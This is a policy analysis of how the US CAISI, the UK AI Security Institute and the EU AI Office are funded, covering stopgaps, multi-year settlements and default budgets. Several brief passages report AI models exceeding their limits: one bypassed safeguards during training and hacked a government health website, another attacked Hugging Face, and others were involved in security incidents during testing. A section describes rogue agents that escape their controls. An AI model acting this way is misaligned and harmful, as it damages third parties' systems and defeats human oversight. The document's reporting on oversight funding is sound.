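If the centre is missing, the administration has requested a much larger annual budget for it without asking for early access to any of the money. An anomaly at the requested rate would release $5.33 million by day 72 instead of $1.97 million. A more modest one could keep the $10 million rate and let the centre draw, say, half of that money in the first quarter to sign its computing contracts. This should be easier to defend because it would not increase the year's total. However, the centre would have less to spend later if Congress cut its budget.

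A small programme is at a disadvantage here. Congress is deciding on submarines worth thousands of times CAISI's annual budget, so $3 million for AI testing is unlikely to get much attention unless a member of the appropriations committees takes it up.

### Bills that would raise the budget

H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire,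 then withdrew that proposal.

Two people familiar with the discussions gave Transformer a more procedural explanation, saying that a House rule prevents bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million in this case. The two accounts differ on whether anyone formally offered the larger sum, but both explanations could be true. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

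An authorisation permits a programme and indicates how much Congress may give it, but provides no money. Even a $100 million authorisation would leave CAISI with its $1.97 million until 11 December. Congress would still have to appropriate the larger sum in an annual bill or write an anomaly into a stopgap law. H.R. 9363 will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

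The administration's appropriations request is closer to producing money. It would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million, or $28 million in NIST's rounded figures. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 it expects twelve with the increase and five without it. NIST made these forecasts to support its own request, and the number of reports doesn't measure how thorough each test is.

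The request that includes this increase would cut NIST's total funding from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. AI is the only part of NIST's research programme that would grow. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill on a party-line vote, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. That bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and 14 per cent less than in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal. An increase for CAISI would therefore have to come out of other laboratory work.

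The Senate committee published its draft in November. The opening pages of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* support AI research at NIST in general terms and propose about $81.1 billion for the whole bill. The House version provides $77.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. Neither total guarantees CAISI a particular share.

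A new Congress may settle the centre's budget. Democrats take control in January, and Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's appropriators, wants a stopgap into the new year, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The change may not hurt CAISI, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, but a stopgap would mean more months of funding at the old rate.

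### What the centre put first

While its budget stayed flat, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to the renegotiated ones it already had. The agreements covered testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could measure the underlying model's capabilities.

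CAISI has not published a list of what it postponed, so we can only infer its priorities from what it did. It seems to have put national security tests first, especially tests of cyberattack and of chemical and biological weapons capabilities, along with assessments of Chinese models. This is a sensible order for a small unit with confidential access, because outside researchers can study a released model but usually cannot test an unreleased one with its safeguards removed. Public reports were a small part of the centre's output even before the White House intervened. NIST expected to publish four a year without extra money, while the centre had completed 40 evaluations since its founding.

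CAISI also worked with others on some of its testing methods. In March it partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of testing AI systems without exposing confidential data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It worked with the General Services Administration on evaluation methods and launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Partnerships like these can help a centre do more on the same budget, but each one takes up the time of the few people who know how to run the tests.

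Some evidence suggests the centre was doing less than its British counterpart, which has several times its budget. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because some of its findings may be classified or unpublished.

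### Orders that a reserve cannot prevent

Several of CAISI's worst setbacks in 2026 had little to do with money. In April the White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned within months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

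In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. In November, the Associated Press was still describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

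Control of the centre shifted as well. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Department of Commerce made the move necessary. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

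If CAISI had held $100 million in no-year funds on 1 June 2026, it could have hired more testers and bought more computing, but it would still have lost its director in April and had to stop publishing. A stopgap exception or a legal ruling that testing may continue through a lapse would not have prevented either. Those measures protect an organisation's ability to work, while the June order restricted what CAISI could do with the results.

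There are reasonable arguments for closer White House control. A report on how well a model can break into networks may help attackers, and officials making decisions about a dangerous model need to hear from the people who tested it. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics worry that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. With publication stopped, outsiders can do little to check whether this has happened.

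The explanatory statement gives CAISI "up to" a set amount, with no minimum, so an administration that lost interest in the centre could shrink it without asking Congress to change the law. A permanent director would normally resist this inside the department and prepare the case for an anomaly, but an acting director who also has the rest of NIST to run has less time for either.

Protection against such orders has to come from rules about the centre's duties. H.R. 9363 would give the centre a basis in law, so abolishing it would require another law. Congress could also require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, with an exception for classified details. An evaluation unit can agree with its partners in advance that they may publish the methods they developed together.

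### Is $10 million too little?

Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people able to test AI models can easily earn more in private companies. He wants the centre to attract talented people to work there temporarily. At the same hearing, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. He estimated that CAISI needs close to $100 million a year.

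OpenAI has also called for the centre to have more resources. Its view deserves some weight because it has worked with the centre's testers. But it also has an interest in the outcome, since a civilian centre with voluntary agreements may be easier for a developer to deal with than the security agencies that have been gaining influence.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, has warned that more testing could slow the release of useful products. An understaffed testing centre can also cause delay if companies have to wait for its results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what role remains for government testers if the largest companies also hire their own outside evaluators. Those evaluators depend on the companies for access, so a tester the companies do not pay is still useful, but the government has not clearly explained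 how it would use its testers' results.

The objection that extra money would not give the centre authority is harder to answer. A larger budget would improve its evidence, but no one would have to act on it. Companies don't have to follow CAISI's advice now, and Transformer found that the centre's tests had little influence on the administration's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million the centre would do much the same work "but maybe a little bit better".

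It is also unclear how fast the centre could spend the money. NIST's AI programme committed only three-quarters of its 2025 appropriation, though mass dismissals and a budget settled in March made that year unusual, and the figure does not show how much of the shortfall was CAISI's. Still, a jump to $100 million would be difficult for a unit that has lost staff and has no permanent leader. The administration's figure of $27 million is easier to justify, since NIST has at least said which posts and tests it would pay for.

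The wording of the appropriation will determine how much of the money the centre can rely on. If the bill required NIST to spend "not less than" $27 million on CAISI and made the money available until expended, the centre could build up a balance for the next lapse and the department could not spend the money on something else. NIST would lose some flexibility and might have unused money if the centre could not hire. Putting "up to $27 million" in an explanatory statement instead would avoid that problem, but the centre's managers would still have to negotiate for their budget each spring.

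## The UK AI Security Institute and a four-year settlement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a published budget for every year to March 2030, while CAISI's funding, at $10 million a year, is settled only until 11 December. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI at the time, published the figures in October 2025. It allocated £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million, or roughly $80 million, for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). A footnote described the four-year total of £240 million as funding "to maintain current operations". In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million.

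### A plan for four years, a vote every year

British governments plan their spending through spending reviews, in which the Treasury negotiates with each department and sets a ceiling for each of the next few years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set ceilings for day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and for capital investment up to 2029–30, with each financial year starting on 1 April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts research as capital, meaning spending whose value lasts beyond the year. It listed AISI among its research programmes, which is probably why the institute has a figure for 2029–30.

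A spending review is a government plan that Parliament does not enact into law. Members of Parliament (MPs) authorise spending one year at a time by voting on Estimates, in which each department states how much it needs and for what purposes. They vote on large totals, such as DSIT's £14.5 billion capital total for 2025–26, of which AISI made up about 0.5 per cent. AISI's figure appeared in a background table, which DSIT (2026) warned was not "a firm spending commitment".

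Formally, AISI's money is no better protected than CAISI's, which also depends on an explanatory document. But a British government normally controls the vote on its spending because it has a majority in the House of Commons. MPs can reduce or reject an Estimate but cannot increase it, and by convention a government that could not get its spending through the Commons would have to resign or call an election. An American-style funding lapse is therefore very unlikely, and the greater risk to AISI's funding is that ministers change their own plan.

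### What inflation takes from a flat budget

DSIT set AISI's budget in cash, so it will buy less than planned if prices rise faster than expected, which now looks likely. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on Budget day, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, raised its March forecast for consumer price inflation in 2027 from 2 per cent to 3½ per cent. It expects 2 per cent in 2028. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) gives the 2027 figure more precisely as 3.4 per cent.

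If inflation stays at 2 per cent in 2029, and calendar years are treated as financial years, prices will rise by 7.6 per cent between 2026–27 and 2029–30 (1.034 × 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.076). AISI's £60 million in the final year would then buy what £55.8 million buys in 2026–27, a loss of £4.2 million, or 7 per cent. If inflation in 2027 were also 2 per cent, instead of 3.4 per cent, the loss would be £3.5 million.

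The drop is much larger measured from 2025–26, because AISI's budget fell in cash terms from £66 million that year to £60 million the next. Allowing for inflation, matching the 2025–26 budget would take about £73 million in 2029–30, and £60 million is 18 per cent less. It is hard to see how the institute could maintain its operations on that, unless the 2025–26 figure included one-off costs. AISI is the only one of the nine programmes in DSIT's table with the same amount in all four years. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, rises from £131 million to £145 million.

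Consumer prices are only a rough guide to the costs of a testing institute, which needs specialist staff and a lot of computing. Take a hypothetical institute with a flat budget of £60 million a year, which initially spends half on staff and half on computing and contracts. If pay rises by 3 per cent a year and the number of staff stays the same, the pay bill reaches £32.8 million by the fourth year. That leaves £27.2 million for computing and contracts, a cut of about 16 per cent after inflation.

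### The extra £120 million

The new money could easily outweigh these losses, but it is unclear which years it covers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released four days before the Budget, gives no dates for AISI's sum, though it does give a period for the AI Economics Institute's £23 million ("over the next three years"). Professional Security (2026), a trade publication, also gives only the total for AISI in its summary of the Budget.

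The table spreads the money evenly over three possible periods, assuming that it comes on top of the existing £60 million a year.

| Years covered (assumed) | Extra per year | AISI's total in those years | 2029–30 total at 2026–27 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million | £83.7 million |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million | £93.0 million |
| 2027–28 and 2028–29 only | £60 million | £120 million | £55.8 million |

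The middle row may be the most likely, since three years would take AISI to the end of its current settlement, but this is a guess. The last row would be the hardest to manage, because AISI would double in size and then have to halve in April 2029, with staff and computing contracts chosen for the larger budget. Until the Treasury publishes year-by-year figures, the institute's managers would be wise to spend the extra money on commitments they can end, such as fixed-term posts and short computing contracts.

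The increase came after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers had set the four-year budget at £240 million in June 2025, then raised it by half 16 months later. Since the government could reopen the budget this easily to raise it, it could also do so to make cuts.

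### How money reaches the institute, and moves between years

Parliament usually approves the main Estimates in July, more than three months into the financial year, so it passes a Vote on Account before 1 April to give each department an advance, normally 45 per cent of the current year's amount. If AISI received a proportionate share on a £60 million budget, it would have £27 million, enough to last until about the second week of September. The current US stopgap releases less than 20 per cent of a year's money. More importantly, British departments routinely get the advance every year, so nobody at AISI has to prepare for a possible closure each spring.

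Departments can ask Parliament to change their totals late in the year through Supplementary Estimates. In February 2026, DSIT asked to cut its capital total by £183.2 million and raise its day-to-day total by £105.5 million. By then it put AISI's research budget at £69.0 million, £3 million above the figure it had published in October. DSIT explained only changes of more than 10 per cent, so it gave no reason for the increase, but it had been moving spare money between programmes and AISI may have received some. Even with a spending review in place, the current year's budget can take a long time to settle. DSIT had not confirmed its research budgets when it submitted the main Estimate, and it published AISI's figure for 2025–26 seven months into the year.

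Unspent money does not normally carry over to the next financial year. The main way around this is Budget Exchange, which lets a department give up a forecast underspend this year in return for a matching increase next year. Suppose AISI learns in December that a £5 million delivery of computing equipment will slip from February to May. Its department can give up the £5 million in the Supplementary Estimate and, if the Treasury agrees, get it back in April. If AISI learns of the delay in March, it is probably too late. And since the exchange is between the Treasury and the department, the department could spend the returned money on something else.

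DSIT used this method for much larger sums in 2025–26. It moved £180.0 million for EU research programmes into later years, along with £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage and £14.5 million for a life sciences manufacturing fund.

The Treasury holds a Reserve for costs that a department did not foresee and cannot absorb. A plausible example appears in DSIT's Supplementary Estimate. After ministers announced an investment in the satellite operator Eutelsat in summer 2025, the Treasury gave the department £141.0 million in capital and £15.2 million in day-to-day funding. DSIT listed both under "Reserve claims and spending pressures", a heading that also covers some extra depreciation and does not show which items were Reserve claims. The Treasury provided this £156.2 million, more than two and a half times AISI's annual budget, within a year for an investment that ministers wanted. AISI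 could not make a Reserve claim itself. It would have to persuade DSIT to make one, and the Treasury would normally expect DSIT to look for savings first.

The Reserve provides room in the budget, but the department still needs Parliament's authority to spend. Suppose an AI incident in May leads the Treasury to approve £20 million, and Parliament will not vote on Supplementary Estimates until the following March. A large department can usually pay in the meantime out of what Parliament has already voted. If it is short of cash, or the work is a new service that Parliament has not approved, it can ask the Treasury for an advance from the Contingencies Fund, which covers urgent spending. The department repays the advance once Parliament has voted the money. The law normally limits the fund to 2 per cent of the previous year's voted spending.

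AISI depends on the Vote on Account and the Estimates because its department, DSIT, does. There is no sign that AISI used the other devices in 2025–26. DSIT did not name it in the Reserve or Budget Exchange items, or mention a Contingencies Fund advance for it.

### What ministers can change

DSIT presented its four-year figures as a guide, not a promise, and said it would "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". Another allocation in the same table as AISI's has already changed sharply. In October 2025 DSIT gave the Office for Life Sciences £129 million for research that year, and by February the figure was £22.3 million. Most of this was probably a change in who managed the money, since £43.1 million went to the health department and the devolved governments and the rest to the main research funding body. The work may have continued elsewhere, but the office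 lost control of five-sixths of its research budget in a little over three months.

A ring fence would make this harder, because a department needs the Treasury's permission to spend savings from a budget the Treasury has ring-fenced on anything else. The ring fences that DSIT listed in February 2026 covered depreciation and certain loans and investments, but not AISI. DSIT was negotiating a new set at the time.

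In July 2026, less than four months into the settlement's first year, Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and split DSIT's work among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI had been one of DSIT's directorates, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities*. A directorate has no separate legal existence, so Burnham did not need an Act of Parliament to move it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another programme in DSIT's table, has more protection because the 2022 Act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, but its money depends on the same annual vote.

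The budget may take longer to move than the staff. The government's cyber security teams moved in the opposite direction, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, in June 2025, but their budget did not move until the Supplementary Estimate of February 2026. DSIT also had to add the teams' work to its ambit, the formal description of what a department may spend its voted money on. On the same timetable, AISI's budget would move in early 2027. AISI's managers will want written confirmation that its £60 million a year will move too, because the Cabinet Office did not mention the budget when it announced the move.

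An institute can also lose staff when it is reorganised. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The same article cites industry estimates that the changes could take up six months. On the other hand, AISI is now closer to the Prime Minister, and it received its £120 million three months after the move. It might have received that money because of the security incidents even without the move.

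The next spending review, due in 2027, could replace the figures for the later years. Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reports that Healey has put off decisions on how to meet Britain's defence commitments until that review. The OBR lists defence, public sector pay and inflation among the pressures on departmental budgets. Abolishing AISI would do little to relieve them, as £60 million is 0.4 per cent of the £15 billion margin by which the Chancellor expects to meet his borrowing rule. But a department looking for savings will start with what it can legally cut, and no law requires the government to have an AISI.

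The settlement is secure for the current year and fairly secure for the next, but the amounts for 2028–29 and 2029–30 are better treated as provisional.

The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A guaranteed budget would not have given AISI access, because the obstacle was permission rather than money, as with the White House's orders to CAISI. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October 2026, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

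### What a known budget allows

An uncertain four-year plan is still much more useful than 72 days of funding. Suppose a testing unit wants £9 million of computing over three years. A British manager with a planned budget of £60 million a year knows the contract would take 5 per cent of each year's budget, and can negotiate a lower price in return for the longer commitment. A US manager on stopgap funding has much less to bargain with.

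A multi-year budget also helps with hiring. An institute that cannot match AI companies' pay has to offer researchers something else. It can more credibly offer a three-year post and a research project of the same length if its budget covers all three years. Managers can also recruit a replacement before someone leaves, without waiting to learn whether next year's budget will cover the salary.

Signing contracts also gives some protection. If ministers cut the budget in the second year, the government still has to honour the computing contract or pay to get out of it, so the cut saves less. But if AISI had committed £50 million of its £60 million and then lost £12 million, it could not cover its commitments even after stopping everything else. A break clause after each year would raise the contract's price but let managers end it early.

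AISI cannot use its multi-year budget to build a reserve. If it holds back £3 million for emergencies in 2026–27 and none happen, it loses the money in March unless the department arranges a Budget Exchange in time. Managers therefore have an incentive to spend what is left late in the financial year. They could keep a list of useful purchases, such as extra computing time for postponed tests, and release the money in January if it is still unspent.

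### A standing unit for rogue AI agents

The Budget also included £40 million to set up a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security. An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. An agent goes rogue when it acts outside its instructions or escapes its controls. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

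The unit would be a standing team, with staff, equipment and procedures in place before an incident, so it could start work immediately. The Treasury's Reserve can supply far more money, but only after officials have made a case and ministers have agreed to it, and an AI agent moving through a hospital's network may do its damage in the hours before they agree. Because the unit's size would be fixed, a large incident would still require a Reserve claim or staff borrowed from elsewhere.

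Whether £40 million is enough depends partly on how long it has to last, which is again unclear. Over three years, it would come to £13.3 million a year. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes five or six people, allowing for leave and training, so a team with four people always on duty would need 20 to 24. At an assumed £150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £3 million to £3.6 million a year. That leaves a reasonable amount for investigators, computing and exercises. If the money is only to set up the unit, the government will need to find the running costs in the next spending review.

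The unit's relationship to AISI also needs settling. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture department would work together on ways to respond to and contain agentic incidents. Many of the details were still undecided. A response team would probably want to call on AISI's testers because they know the models well, but those testers might then miss the chance to test another model before its release. The two bodies could agree in advance how many testers the unit may borrow, for how long, and who pays.

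The unit will also need to learn about incidents quickly. Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Without a legal duty to report, the unit would have to rely partly on companies choosing to disclose that they had lost control of an agent.

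## The EU AI Office and budgets that continue by default

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

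The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has no separate budget, so its money depends on the EU's annual budget and on a seven-year plan that ends in December 2027. If the EU starts a year without an annual budget, EU treaty rules let spending continue month by month, so the office would stay open.

### A regulator on an investment programme's money

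Most of the money for the office's latest expansion comes from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund of about €8 billion for 2021–27 that mainly supports supercomputers, AI projects, cybersecurity and digital skills. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that would give the office new enforcement tasks. The proposal's financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, estimates their cost. The EU has since adopted the amendments, and the final version may have changed the costs.

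| Budget line | What it pays for | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 04 03, Digital Europe's AI projects | Work already earmarked for the office | €0.500 million | €0.500 million |
| 02 01 30 01, Digital Europe's support costs | 48 contract agents and seconded experts | €2.642 million | €6.283 million |
| Commission administration, including 20 02 06 | Five officials and other costs | €0.965 million | €0.965 million |
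| Total for the new tasks | | €4.107 million | €7.748 million |

The Commission planned to take the larger support sum for 2027 from Digital Europe's AI projects, so expanding the regulator would reduce funding for the technology it regulates. The same budget lines also pay for other work, which makes the office's total cost hard to determine. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, less than half the £100 million AISI started with.

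Only five of the 53 posts in the costing are for officials, who normally have permanent jobs. Contract agents would fill 43, and national governments would lend experts for the other five. The office expected to move 15 people from its existing staff and recruit 38, the number Fortune (2026) also gave for the expansion in July. The Commission puts the annual cost at about €101,000 for a contract agent or seconded expert and €188,000 for an official.

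The Commission has since advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, probably for much the same expansion. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the contracts last one year at first and can run to six years in total. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the hiring, depending on the 2027 budget and the next seven-year spending plan. Someone who starts in March 2027 would need a renewal in March 2028, under a spending plan that the EU has not yet agreed.

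The recruits would join two units with a combined 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a Commission reply to Parliament, puts the whole office at more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, suggests that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, and attributes the slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. A budget frozen at last year's level would do real harm to an office this far below the size it may need.

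### One twelfth a month

The EU's financial year starts on 1 January. If no budget has been adopted by then, Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's appropriations each month. The limit applies separately to each chapter, a group of related budget lines. If the draft budget for the new year proposes less for a chapter, the limit is one twelfth of that lower amount. EU officials call these monthly amounts provisional twelfths.

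The Commission's *Questions and answers on Draft Annual Budget 2026* lists €1.00 billion for Digital Europe for the year. If a budget of that size continued by default, the programme could pay out one-twelfth of that, or €83.3 million, each month.

Funding for the office's new staff would be tighter. Their budget line had €2.642 million in 2026, so if the EU entered 2027 without a budget, the line would get one twelfth of that, or €220,000, each month. But the 2026 amount was based on only six months' work. If all 48 contract agents and seconded experts were already at work, their pay would come to €405,000 a month, and the default would cover little more than half of it. Including other costs, the Commission had planned to spend €524,000 a month on this line in 2027.

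In practice the Commission could probably cover the difference, because the limit applies to the whole chapter, which also includes support money for other investment programmes. Those programmes would then have less. A new task, such as an incident desk open at night, would also have to compete with them for money. A new programme with its own chapter would get nothing, because it had no appropriation the year before.

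The EU's default rules allow larger contracts. At the start of the year, the Financial Regulation lets the Commission commit a quarter of a budget chapter's appropriations from the previous year, plus a twelfth for each month that has passed. A hypothetical testing unit with a €10 million chapter could sign a €3 million computing contract in February, when its limit would reach €3.33 million. An American unit with $10 million a year could not sign a contract of that size using only its share of the current 72-day stopgap.

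The Council, where national governments vote, may also authorise more than a twelfth if the Commission proposes it. The usual maximum is four twelfths in total, and the European Parliament has 30 days to reduce the extra amount.

The EU's predecessor, the European Community, ran on provisional twelfths for half of 1980 after Parliament rejected that year's budget. A repeat in January 2027 looks unlikely, because negotiators agreed a 2027 budget on 11 November and Parliament scheduled its final vote for later that month (European Parliament, *Budgetary procedure 2027*, 2026). The deal provides €22.0 billion for "single market, innovation and digital", the heading that includes Digital Europe (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes deal on €211.5b 2027 budget amid taxpayer burden concerns*). Once the budget is law, provisional twelfths no longer apply, even if the budget gives the AI Office less than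 it had before.

### When the seven-year budget ends

The larger uncertainty for the office begins in January 2028, after the EU's current seven-year budget ends. This budget, the multiannual financial framework for 2021 to 2027, sets a ceiling on each broad category of spending, and every annual budget must stay within those ceilings. If the EU has not adopted a successor by the end of 2027, Article 312(4) of the treaty extends the 2027 ceilings until it does.

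A ceiling only limits spending, so the EU would still need an annual budget for 2028 or have to fall back on provisional twelfths. Article 310(3) of the treaty also requires, with some exceptions, a legally binding act as a basis for the spending. The law that created Digital Europe set it up for 2021 to 2027, and neither the extended ceilings nor the twelfths would renew it.

This matters more for the office's contract staff than for its officials, whose pay comes from the Commission's ordinary administration and does not depend on a spending programme. The Commission could argue that the AI Act, which has no end date, is enough of a basis for paying the people who enforce it. It could also rely on a provision that allows some Digital Europe support spending after 2027 for managing unfinished projects, but evaluating a company's model is hard to describe as managing a Digital Europe project.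 The safest solution would be a short law extending the programme. The EU did something similar for farm subsidies in 2021 and 2022, when the new subsidy rules were late.

Programme laws can be late even if the framework is on time. The EU adopted the current framework in December 2020 but adopted the Digital Europe law only on 29 April 2021, then backdated it to 1 January. A similar delay in 2028 would cover the months when many of the office's new one-year contracts need renewal.

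The Commission wants to fold Digital Europe into a much larger competitiveness fund from 2028. António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, and Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, have each proposed a smaller total EU budget than the Commission did. The table's figures are in current prices and come from *Evropski svet predlaga za 204 milijarde evrov manjši proračun EU*, published by the Slovenian news site 24ur.

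| Proposal for 2028–34 | Total | Competitiveness fund |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1,984.9 billion | €409.3 billion |
| Irish presidency, October 2026 | €1,825.5 billion | €362.0 billion |
| Costa, November 2026 | €1,780.9 billion | €340.0 billion |

Costa's plan would also cut administrative spending by €9 billion, or 7.7 per cent, compared with the Commission's proposal, according to Infostart's *Magyarországot is érintő EU-elképzelést ismertettek* (2026). It would still more than double spending on competitiveness compared with the current framework.

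None of these headline figures is for AI oversight. The closest is the Commission's estimate that the office's new tasks will cost €8.2 million a year after 2027. That is less than 0.02 per cent of average annual spending under Costa's competitiveness fund, so the money would be easy to find. But leaders who are arguing about farm subsidies and defence will not give much attention to a sum this small.

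Leaders met on 26 November without reaching a deal. Costa's package is worth €1.58 trillion, apparently at constant prices, and needs the support of all 27 governments and a majority in Parliament, according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the Nordic states want a smaller budget, while a larger group is defending farm subsidies and funds for poorer regions. Insiders expected a December summit to last four or five days. The Irish Times' *Brussels political theatre sets stage for marathon EU budget showdown* (2026) describes leaders defending national interests in public while privately preparing for long negotiations.

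Failure to reach a deal in December would not stop any of the office's work, because the current framework runs for another year. But it would push the talks closer to the French presidential election in spring 2027, and officials fear that a victory for Marine Le Pen would make a deal harder. The delay would also leave less time to pass the programme laws.

### Automatic renewal in the United States

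Senators James Lankford, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, sponsor the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, the US bill for automatic two-week stopgaps. To keep up the pressure for a deal, the bill would bar members of Congress from using official or campaign money to travel while the stopgaps were running. Neither chamber could adjourn for more than 23 hours, and spending bills would take priority over almost all other business.

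Under the bill, CAISI would receive about $384,000 every two weeks on a $10 million budget. Over the 43-day lapse of 2025, it would have received $1.18 million, enough to pay its staff and continue testing. Its managers would not have had to decide which tests were legally "excepted", and its staff would not have lost 29 working days. This is a strong argument for the bill, because the centre may get only a few weeks with an unreleased model.

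The main argument against continuing budgets by default is that it removes much of the pressure a shutdown puts on legislators to agree. North Carolina offers some evidence for this. Its law continues recurring spending at the previous year's level when the budget is late. After Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the budget in 2019, the state went without a comprehensive one until November 2021, though legislators passed smaller bills for particular needs. Spain's constitution also extends the old budget automatically, and the country ran on its 2023 budget throughout 2024 and 2025.

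It is hard to say how much of the delay the default caused, because North Carolina's governor and legislature were also in a bitter dispute about health insurance for poorer residents, and Spain had a minority government. Budgets can also be late without a default, as in Pennsylvania, where the 2025 budget was more than four months late and schools and counties waited for state money. Wisconsin has a default and has sometimes passed its budget months late, but its agencies stayed open. The default probably makes long delays more likely, but it makes them much less damaging for anyone who already has funding.

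Bodies whose work is growing are most likely to lose out when budgets continue by default. Spain's government drafted the 2023 budget before the release of ChatGPT, and two years later its ministries were still starting from those figures. A legislator who is content with last year's spending can block a new budget, and an AI testing centre that needs to triple in size cannot force a decision. Legislators can make exceptions, as the North Carolina bills show, but they have to want them enough to pass a separate law.

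Automatic stopgaps could also make exceptions harder to get in the US. If funding renewed by itself, Congress might not have to pass a stopgap bill, and CAISI would lose the chance to request an exception (an "anomaly") in one.

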